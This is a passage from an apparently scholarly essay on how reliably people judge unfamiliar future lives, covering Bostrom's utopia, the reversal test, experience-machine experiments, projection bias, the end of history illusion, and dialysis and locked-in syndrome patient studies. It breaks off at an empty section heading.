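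Bostrom calls losing one's job to a machine "shallow redundancy", the milder part of this change. His answer is a *leisure culture*, in which schools and customs would prepare people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation, and to develop their abilities outside a job. Such a culture would help with the nurse's fear that World A would be like her sick leave. In his review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Matthew Hammerton finds this discussion persuasive and praises its historical examples.

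"Deep redundancy" goes further, because people no longer need effort even to improve themselves. Tiny machines could exercise the nurse's body while she slept. Brain editing could give her a violinist's skill overnight, without practice. In the milder World A, playing well would still have been her achievement.

Boredom need not be a problem in a world without work. Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review*, his essay on Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, that the technology could supply any pleasure, and even the feeling that life is meaningful. People worry that they would feel fulfilled without having anything to feel fulfilled about, as in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that provides any experience on request. Alexander describes how Bostrom responds to people who hold stricter and stricter standards for a life that isn't a cheat.

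Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could spend her time on art and science, with enhanced powers of appreciation. If she exhausted the great works, she could still enjoy a cup of tea, since her 162,330th cup may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Someone who wants a challenge could climb Everest on foot. Climbers today do not think the climb is pointless, even though people can reach the top by helicopter.

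Someone who wants to make a difference to others is harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber would then have somebody to help, and the first person would help the climber by providing a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky. He reports that the best remaining answer is ritual, because a robot cannot fast on someone's behalf or keep her promise to honour her grandmother.

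The nurse can apply the Everest arrangement to her own case by imagining that some people in World A offered to stay ill so that she would have patients. She would probably be horrified. If so, she wants people to be well more than she wants to be needed. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that people care far more about cancer being gone than about the work of getting rid of it. The nurse might still feel a loss in World A, but it would be odd for her to call the absence of sick people a fault in it.

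Philosophers disagree about how serious that loss would be. Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which people in a post-instrumental world could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that exist, and develops a theory on which it can be. Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory leaves room for meaning in utopia, but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh the two, which Bostrom does not give.

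Alexander complains that none of the many short stories in Bostrom's book is set in utopia. He doubts he could write a convincing utopian story himself, because when he imagines the details, some of Bostrom's answers seem to fail. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would lift, a weightlifting contest might not be very interesting. If science established which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, of setting aside zones where the helpful machines do not operate and a climber who falls can die.

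His demand for a story is a useful check on the nurse's judgment. If she can say "a life full of art and friendship" but cannot describe a Tuesday afternoon in it, she may be approving of the words rather than the life. But her inability to describe it does not show that the life would be bad, since a medieval peasant could not have described an afternoon in an office.

### Forty hours and the reversal test

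The nurse wants to keep what she has. Many people would probably say something similar about society as a whole, and think a 10-hour week and a 70-hour week are both worse than a 40-hour one. They may be right, or they may prefer 40 hours because they are used to it.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose the combination they already had and 5.8% chose the other group's.

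Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can increase or decrease by degrees. When people think a change in one direction would be bad, the test asks them about a change in the opposite direction. Anyone who rejects both has to explain why the present level is better than those on either side. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, because most levels are not the best and it would be a coincidence if society had settled on the best one.

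The average working week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late 19th century to fewer than 40 today, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Someone in 1890 could have defended a 60-hour week as confidently as someone today might defend a 40-hour one. The ideal working week may have become shorter as people grew richer, but anyone who believes this should expect it to keep getting shorter if people continue to grow richer.

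The comparison of 10, 40 and 70 hours is nevertheless a weak use of the test. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that its verdict is less definite for large changes. Suppose that life gets steadily better up to some number of hours and steadily worse after it, and that this best number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. Someone who thinks 10 and 70 are both worse than 40 is committed only to a best number between 10 and 70, which has a 75% chance of being true. Someone who also thinks 39 and 41 are both worse than 40 must place the best number between 39 and 41, which has only a 2.5% chance of being true and so needs much more explanation.

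One good way to meet the challenge is to point to the difficulty of switching. Bostrom and Ord's example is the American system of weights and measures, which people might sensibly keep even if they agree that metric units are better. Similarly, school days, childcare and hospital rotas are all organised around something like the present working week. But people would go through the disruption only once, and a better week would benefit them permanently. Risk is another good answer if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. A person could also answer that she cares only about benefits to people who will exist anyway, and doubts that becoming somebody very different would benefit her.

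The defender could also explain directly why the best number is near 40. On the nurse's ward, a much shorter week would leave patients without care, and a much longer one would lead tired staff to make mistakes. That is a good reason to keep hours close to what they are now, at least until the hospital can hire more nurses. But it does not apply in World A, where patients would not go without care if she stayed at home. Her verdict on hours can therefore be sound on her ward without being evidence about World A.

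Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's test needs modifying and is useful in fewer situations than they think. He also believes that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the *double reversal test*, partly to deal with the burdens of adjusting to a change. In their example, poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison.

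The same reasoning applies to working hours. Suppose that a crop disease raises the work needed to feed and house everyone from 40 hours a week to 50, and engineers build machines that permanently save 10 hours, so the week stays at 40. When the disease dies out years later, the week will fall to 30 unless somebody acts. A person who thinks that 30 is worse than 40 ought to want some of the machines destroyed, or 10 hours of chores invented. If she wants neither, she has a strong reason to think that the machines would be worth building today. The difficulty of adjusting to a 30-hour week does not explain her objection to building them today, because she would face the same difficulty when the disease died out.

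Bostrom and Ord also consider repeating the test through a series of disasters. If the nurse repeats the story of the crop disease, her work week falls to 20 hours, then 10, then none. She may welcome each step until machines take over the care of patients, and then want to stop. She would have learned that her objection to World A is about patient care, and that she never minded losing the other hours. She might instead approve of every step and still dislike having no work at the end. Her verdicts would then conflict, and she could not use the test to decide which to give up.

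### Good futures that seem wrong

People may also be poor judges of World A because a much better future could shock them by being better. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the 18th century to the early 21st. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects people today to react the same way to a future that had gone well.

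He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying fallacy. Most possible changes make things worse, and bad changes shock people too. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten strange futures would be better than the present, and that the nurse would be shocked by 90% of the better ones and all of the others. Learning that a future shocks her would then lower the chance that it is better only from 10% to about 9%, so her shock would be hardly any evidence at all.

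Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He believed strongly that scientific knowledge should be public, so in this world he abolished textbooks and made it rude to discuss science openly, like revealing the end of a film. To his surprise, he found the world attractive and began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He also wondered whether his earlier, safer visions appealed to him mainly because he lived in constant danger of death or injury. But he admits that it took serious effort not to get carried away, and he suspects that a vision which suits one person too well is a trap. It is therefore unclear whether he discovered something about his values or talked himself into liking the world he had imagined.

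*Visualizing Utopia*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes a related difficulty. A utopia close to present life sounds like a clear improvement but inspires no one, while a more radical one sounds both more perfect and more frightening.

Hanson thinks our descendants will differ from us in habits and attitudes as much as we differ from our ancestors, and that historical fiction hides how different our ancestors were by making them too modern. Caplan disagrees because he finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction. The two claims are partly compatible, since jealousy and ambition may last for centuries while opinions about work and idleness change completely.

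In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that some ways of life are too remote for this kind of verdict. He distinguished outlooks that are real options for a group from those that are not. An outlook is a real option if people already hold it, or if they could come to live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves. The outlook of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone today. Williams's *relativism of distance* is the view that there is no point in judging such a remote outlook right or wrong, although people can still study it. He allowed that judgements about justice might be an exception.

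The milder World A is probably a real option for the nurse, since some people already live without needing a job. But she could not live as an em just by changing her mind. If Williams is right, there would be little point in her judging em life, so her verdict might be neither reliable nor unreliable. Caplan's worry about tortured workers might still apply, since it is partly about justice.

This conclusion is weaker for future ways of life, because people alive now may help decide whether anyone ever lives as an em, while nobody can change how the samurai lived. They have to form some view of that life, however remote it is, or leave the decision to others. Hanson seems to accept this. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes him as saying that his job is to help readers see their likely descendants clearly, and that if they still want to disown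 them afterwards, he cannot confidently tell them they are wrong.

### What an imagined life can test

Thought experiments are most useful for finding out what a verdict depends on. Hammerton quotes Bostrom, who compares his own book to a "philosophical particle accelerator" in which extreme conditions help people study what their values consist of. The nurse can use a thought experiment to separate the parts of her job that always come together on her ward.

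She still has to imagine whatever the description leaves out. If she knows only how long people in World B work, she has to guess whether they are kind to one another, although kindness mattered most to people in the survey *Choices* cites. Bostrom's mountain palaces and his treadmill both fit an economy of constant work. Readers who picture the palaces will probably judge that economy very differently from readers who picture the treadmill, and neither group can check its picture against anything.

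Testing the nurse's reliability would require something to compare her verdict with. Imagining World B more carefully may give her a better-informed verdict, but she would still be judging from a hospital ward, with her present values. She also cannot check her verdict against the opinions of World B's inhabitants, because those opinions are invented as part of the thought experiment.

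## Experiments on judging and predicting unfamiliar lives

Nobody can visit World A or World B to check the nurse's verdicts, but researchers can test how stable such verdicts are. They can reword the description of an imagined life without changing the important facts, and see whether people change their minds. When people predict their own tastes, researchers can sometimes wait and compare the predictions with the tastes people later have.

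### Plugging in and unplugging

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the 1989 version of Robert Nozick's thought experiment, in which people plug into a machine for the rest of their lives and then forget doing so. They might seem to write a great poem, or to love someone who loves them back. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

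Most readers say they would refuse. Many philosophers took this as decisive evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for her. They argued that the best explanation of the refusals is that contact with reality is valuable in itself. The nurse could similarly argue that if World A still seems empty after she hears how pleasant it is, it must lack something that matters.

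In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should choose to be unplugged.

According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, De Brigard gave each of three versions of the scenario to 24 students. The student's real life is that of a prisoner in a maximum security prison in one version, that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco in another, and is not described in the third. Large majorities refuse Nozick's machine, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% of De Brigard's students chose reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience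 machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, traces the 13% to the prison version, in which 3 of the 24 students chose reality. The students who did not want to wake up in prison may still value reality a good deal.

A fairer test is a neutral version that stresses how different life outside the machine would be from the life the person has known. When De Brigard tested this version, 59% preferred to stay in the machine. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% preferred to stay. So most people keep the life they think they have, whether it is real or simulated. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard also mentions risk aversion, which is easier to defend because a person who knows little about the alternative has some reason to be careful.

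Weijers tried to measure how much of people's usual refusal to enter an experience machine comes from status quo bias. In August 2012 he handed out surveys in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes, and each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Another scenario asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither life was more familiar, and 55% chose the machine.

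The share choosing the machine had therefore risen by about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributes 16 of these to removing distractions from Nozick's wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the stranger's divided past. Only the last change isolates familiarity, but choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since people may be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. The effect of the divided past was also about 12 points in an earlier round of the experiment.

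Even that may overstate the bias. Smith objected that a person who leaves De Brigard's machine also leaves everyone she knows. Weijers later tested how much relationships matter to Americans recruited online. When he offered them a machine with no other real people in it, 42% of 140 said accepting would be best for them. In a separate group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, 68% said they should accept.

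Wanting to stay near one's friends is a good reason to refuse, so it would be wrong to count all attachment to the present as bias. The question about World A is also incomplete, because it does not say whether the nurse would move there alone, leaving behind the people on her ward, or whether everyone would move, in which case she could have lunch with them any day of the week. She might reasonably answer differently in the two cases, so a researcher who did not specify which he meant would not know what she had rejected.

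Many people also judge a different scenario from the one described. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although nothing in the scenario stops them from plugging in as well. Likewise, the nurse might hear that machines look after the sick in World A and still object that somebody has to cover the night shift.

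The experiments weaken the inference from "most people refuse" to "the life lacks something valuable", which the nurse's argument against World A also relies on. They do not show that reality is worthless. Weijers concludes that his own, more careful scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. When Rowland made two lives equally pleasant, more than 90% of people told a stranger to choose the real one, though he did not let them answer that the lives were equally good.

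### What people expect of 2050

Worlds A and B are whole societies, and people may judge a society differently from a single life. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) ran eight studies in which a total of 595 people imagined the year 2050 after a particular change. In three of the studies, people had limited climate change, relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, inequality, technology and education, and in what its people would be like. The researchers then tested which of these expectations were associated with support for the change now, such as willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

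People favoured a change if they expected the society that followed to be warmer and more moral. This was the only expectation consistently linked to support for a change after allowing for other expectations.

Hanson's remark in *Choices* that people care little about future poverty, disease or freedom is based on these findings, but it goes further than they do, because Bain and colleagues did not ask anyone to rank what mattered. *What About The Future Matters?*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes their finding that people were somewhat more likely to support changes they expected to reduce problems such as crime, poverty and disease. The link disappeared only when the researchers controlled for expected warmth and morality. Someone who expects less crime because people will be kinder fits this pattern, and she may care a great deal about crime. The post also criticizes the statistics.

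It is also unclear whether people's expectations of a future society shape their attitudes or result from them. A man who already dislikes marijuana may for that reason expect a colder society once it is legal, and his picture of 2050 would then be no evidence for his view. There is some support for expectations affecting attitudes. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports experiments showing that imagining a sustainable society makes people more willing to act on climate change, depending on how positively they view that society.

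Bain and colleagues did not ask about work. If the pattern also holds for work, the nurse's judgment of World A will depend heavily on whether she expects people without jobs to be kind. She can't tell from the description whether they are, so she may fall back on a common assumption. *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025), a review of this research, finds that people often expect societies to gain in human agency and lose community cohesion unless they act to prevent it. That assumption alone could easily make a society whose machines do all the necessary work seem lonely to her, before she has learned anything about how its people treat one another.

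### Tired people, hungry people and next week

Choices about next week's snack are easy to check, unlike opinions about 2050, which nobody can check yet. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered office workers a snack that would arrive a week later. Some workers chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

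| | Snack arrives when they are hungry | Snack arrives when they are full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

If 78% and 26% reflect what hungry and full people really want, the figure for hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should have fallen from 78% to 26%, but it fell only to 42%. The figure for full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon should have risen from 26% to 78%, but it rose only to 56%. Both groups knew which way their tastes would change but underestimated how much.

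Loewenstein and colleagues call this projection bias and express it in a formula:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Here α measures the strength of the bias. At 0 the person predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change at all. If we treat the snack percentages as utilities, the hungry workers had an α of about 0.3 and the full ones about 0.4. In an experiment with coffee mugs, people who owned a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, and people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed on average that buyers would pay $3.93, even though accurate guesses earned them money. A similar calculation from these prices gives an α of about 0.45.

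Now suppose that the nurse has just finished a run of night shifts. A free day is worth 10 to her today, and after a year without a job it would be worth only 2. If α is 0.5, she predicts

(0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10) = 6

She knows that she will enjoy free days less, but she expects their value to fall by 4 points when it will fall by 8. Suppose she also correctly predicts that a day on the ward would be worth 5 to her by then. She resigns because she expects a free day to be worth 6, and a year later she wishes she had stayed. If α were 0.3, she would predict 4.4 for a free day and keep her job.

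The same formula implies that a rested person will worry too little about World B. If a free day is worth 2 to the nurse at the end of a long holiday and will be worth 10 once she is exhausted, she again predicts 6, and so underestimates how much she will want a break. Anyone who wants her opinion of either world should therefore ask her twice, once after the night shifts and once after the holiday. If her answers differ, her level of tiredness affected at least one of them.

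Her mistakes need not cancel out over time. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who get many chances to buy something, and cannot easily return it, will tend to buy too often, because one day of excessive enthusiasm is enough. Resigning may work the same way, since the nurse can resign after any bad shift but would find it harder to get the job back. But in the same model, people who get used to spending more also come to value income more than they foresaw, and they may work longer hours or retire later than they had planned. A nurse who intends to go down to three days a week at fifty may find when the time comes that she doesn't want to give up the money.

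Some of the evidence for projection bias comes from studies of larger changes in people's circumstances. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how getting or missing a permanent post would affect them, and compared their answers with reports from former assistant professors who had been through it. Loewenstein and Frederick (1997) asked one group how changes such as a decline in sport fishing would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group how similar changes had affected theirs over the past decade. In both studies, people looking ahead expected bigger effects than people looking back reported. But each study compared predictions and reports from different people. Loewenstein and colleagues also built their formula to fit findings like these, so they are not an independent test of it.

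In at least one exception, people get even the direction of the change wrong. They seem to expect that they will get used to noise, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time.

The formula requires 10 and 2 to be on a common scale, a problem that Pettigrew's average of selves also had. It also treats the later figure as the true one. That is reasonable for hunger, but less clearly so if a year at home has left the nurse unable to enjoy what she used to do with a free day, because Mill would not have accepted her as a judge of it.

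### Ten years from now

A person's values usually take years to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked whether people foresee how much they will change over a decade. They recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show. Everyone filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later.

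The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the decade from 30 to 40. Across the whole age range, the younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. Another 2,717 people answered similar questions about how important ten basic values, including success and security, were to them. Again, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but remained among people over 50.

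The psychologist and writer Jarrett (2013) points out in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* that nobody in these studies made a prediction and then answered again ten years later. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the 30-year-olds' predictions may be right. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out with a separate American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a similarity measure where a higher number means less change, the scores were 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so memory seemed accurate and prediction did not. Jarrett notes that the American survey used a different questionnaire. The survey also provides no check on the results about values, which matter more for judging World A.

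A subtler problem is that a good forecaster can appear to have the illusion. Suppose the nurse is sure that in ten years she will be either two points more outgoing or two points less, but has no idea which. Her best single forecast is her present score, which counts as predicting no change. Whichever happens, she will report a change of two points ten years later.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or how much they would change, so that nobody had to guess a direction. People still expected less change than others remembered. If the report had to pick one result, I would put the most weight on this one.

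 It still relies on memory, though.

Memory errors are less of a worry in the study of preferences, because most people can say who their best friend was ten years ago. The researchers asked 7,130 people about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some said whether each was the same as ten years earlier, and others said whether each would be the same in ten years. Again, people expected less change than others remembered. But this gap could appear even if people judged their chances of change correctly. If each of someone's five answers has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for every one, so they would predict no changes even though two would occur on average.

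In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues treat the difference as the amount people would overpay because of the illusion. Jarrett replies that people looking back know things that people looking forward can't, such as how bad the band's later albums were.

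The illusion may well be real, but these studies do not reliably measure its size. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude that they probably won't. Jarrett thinks it is too early for explanations. If their explanation is right, it is a reason to doubt verdicts on World B, since the nurse can barely imagine what she would care about after twenty years there.

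Bauckham, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting our own and others' future preferences*, found a sign of error in people's predictions without waiting to see whether they came true. They asked 67 young adults, with an average age of 20, how much they liked activities such as gardening and birdwatching, and how much they would like them at 70. On a seven-point scale, participants expected their own liking to rise by about 0.5 and that of a typical person their age to rise by about 1.6. Unless the participants' preferences were unusually stable, these predictions cannot both be right, because the participants should, on average, change about as much as a typical person their age.

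Bauckham and colleagues suggest that people may make better long-term decisions if they imagine the present tastes of someone who is already old. This could help, though older people may like birdwatching because of their generation rather than their age. The nurse could try something similar by asking how twenty years in World B would change a colleague. If she thinks the colleague would come to love the long hours but she never would, she should have a reason for the difference.

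### The same moral question, asked again

A prediction about future values starts from present ones, and those may not be steady either. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they drank and how many years of life a transplant would give them. Each session contained 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

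The main results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers changed least when seven of the eight details favoured one patient, and much more when the details were evenly divided.

Carelessness alone would not explain these changes well, because they were concentrated in the cases people found hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail. The models from two sessions were slightly less similar when the sessions were further apart. Random slips alone should not produce that pattern, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

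To look for signs of reconsideration, the researchers divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both counts came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on, and so did the 49 whose answers were stable but whose models were not. They may have worked out what they thought was important, or they may just as well have been getting tired and saving effort by looking only at a patient's children or drinking. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models weighed many details throughout. The remaining 153 were unstable on both counts and kept changing how much weight they gave each detail.

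Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell why a particular person changed her mind from her choices alone, and would also need her reasons. This matters to them because designers who train AI systems on moral preferences usually collect those preferences once. The study's models predicted answers considerably worse for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and a designer who wants to do better has to know whether to follow the newer answers or ignore them.

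The study shows that a single answer is limited evidence of a person's values. If the nurse departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, asking her once will misreport even her present values one time in five. Her choice between World A and her present life involves at least as many conflicting considerations as the harder kidney cases. She should probably answer on several days and write down her reasons.

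### Larger changes and longer times

The studies that check predictions against what people actually want or report cover at most about a decade, and their participants stay in the same society. Bauckham et al. and Bain et al. asked people to look further ahead, to age 70 and to the year 2050 respectively, but had no later answers to compare with the original ones. World A would simultaneously change the nurse's timetable, her friends' timetables and much of what earns respect.

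The formula for projection bias gives a reason to expect bigger errors when people predict unfamiliar lives. The error is α times the difference between the two states, which for the free day was 0.5 × 8, or 4 points. If α stays the same, ten times the difference produces ten times the error. People also mispredict what they will want when hungry, even though they have been hungry thousands of times, so it would be surprising if they did better with a way of life they had never tried.

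But α may vary from one situation to another. Loewenstein and colleagues say their simple formula is too restrictive as a general definition, because a person may be worse at imagining addiction than thirst. The nurse would also think harder about leaving her profession than about choosing a snack. She would talk to her family, do some sums and perhaps try a few months of part-time work. None of these experiments shows how much such preparation helps.

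So the experiments give her more reason to doubt her verdict than to replace it. They suggest that she is probably too attached to her current life and too confident that she will stay the person she is. They don't show whether a free day in World A would be worth 2 or 9 to her. To estimate that, she would need evidence from people whose lives have changed as much as hers would. Some of this evidence comes from people who have become seriously ill or disabled.

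## Patient studies: judgements before and after serious illness or disability

Serious illness can change a person's days as much as World A would change the nurse's, and many people have lived through it. Researchers can ask healthy people what life with kidney failure would be like, and then ask people who have it. Kidney failure is easier to study than most big changes because hardly anybody chooses it. People choose to retire early or join a monastery, so their contentment may only show that the life already suited them.

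Patient studies compare healthy people's judgements of an illness they might one day have with the judgements of patients who have it. If the two groups disagree, the healthy people may have imagined the illness wrongly, the patients may be exaggerating how well they feel, or the groups may mean different things by "happy".

### A week of moods on dialysis

Most people on haemodialysis spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood. In a 1978 study, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but healthy people guessed 0.39. The gap did not show which group was mistaken. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore recorded moods as they happened.

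Researchers gave pocket computers to 49 dialysis patients in Michigan and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random moments, once in every 90 minutes of the day for most participants. At each beep, participants rated their mood just beforehand from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, both groups estimated what their moods would be if they were a typical dialysis patient, and the patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney disease.

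| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate of life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate of life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The recorded gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance, though a true gap of 0.3 would also fit the data. Both are much smaller than the drop in mood of about one point that the healthy participants expected from dialysis. They also expected more unpleasant moments than pleasant ones.

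The patients were also wrong about health. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged only 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the joy of getting well rather than the ordinary weeks that would follow. Mill's judges were supposed to be reliable because they had known both lives. These patients had once been healthy, yet they still overestimated how much better health would feel. If the nurse moved to World B, she might likewise come to know it well but misjudge the life she had left.

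Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the volunteers might have been unusually cheerful. To check, the researchers gave a one-question survey to 126 of those who had declined. About four fifths answered, and their average was 0.74. This is reassuring, though one answer about a typical week is weaker evidence than dozens of answers given during an actual week. The researchers also had no record of the patients' moods before they fell ill.

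A weekly average of how patients feel can hide bad hours. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, 156 dialysis patients answered automated telephone calls four times a day for a week. Many reported more fatigue and worse moods after treatment than at similar times on other days.

A harder problem is that patients may use the scale differently. Someone whose standards have dropped might call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out. But the healthy participants' forecast would be right only if patients had marked their moods about one full step too high on average, a large error on a five-step scale. The researchers also doubted this explanation because earlier work had found a larger gap between patients and healthy people when the points on the scale were more clearly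 defined. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues later tested whether people with lung disease or diabetes used scales differently, and report that they ruled this out (*Are they really that happy?*, 2008). Several researchers worked on both studies, so a test by another team would be welcome.

### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by moving their eyes or blinking. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French patients' association. Respondents had been locked in for a median of eight years.

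The researchers used a scale designed to stop patients from comparing themselves with other patients. A score of +5 stood for the best period of the person's life before the illness, and −5 for the worst period ever. Of the 65 people whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 47 (72%) scored 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. The other 18 had a median score of −4. People may remember their best years as better than they were, which would make their present scores too low.

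The response rate is a more serious weakness. Only 91 of the 168 people replied, and 26 of those left out answers that the analysis needed. The share of the 168 who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made patients look happier than they were. For example, the people with incomplete answers had more pain, and everyone depended on a helper to fill in the form. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics called the headline "Most patients with 'locked-in' syndrome are happy" false. It also quotes a breakdown in which 38 people rated their lives above zero, which implies the other nine of the 47 "happy" patients chose exactly zero.

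Even so, at least 38 people in this condition thought their lives were good, and many healthy people would have expected none to. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, reports that carers and relatives also tend to underestimate patients' quality of life.

Only 21% of the patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important, which is relevant to World A. If a life without important work had to feel empty, we would expect far fewer of them to have scored above zero. They may have valued other things, since 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships.

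Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or unhappier patients may have died before they could be surveyed. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients said their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. But this kind of follow-up still misses everyone who died or stopped answering.

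The patients sounded less content when asked about their future treatment. In Bruno's survey, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and even among the happy patients only half wanted resuscitation. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia (7%) wished for it. Bruno and colleagues admit that the answers about resuscitation make the reports of happiness harder to interpret. A patient might enjoy her days and still not want treatment to extend her life, so we cannot tell from her mood alone whether she thinks her life is worth prolonging.

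They proposed that when a newly locked-in patient asks to die, the decision should wait until the patient's well-being has had time to settle, which may take as long as a year. In effect, the patient's later judgement would confirm or overrule the earlier one.

### Do patients keep the same wishes?

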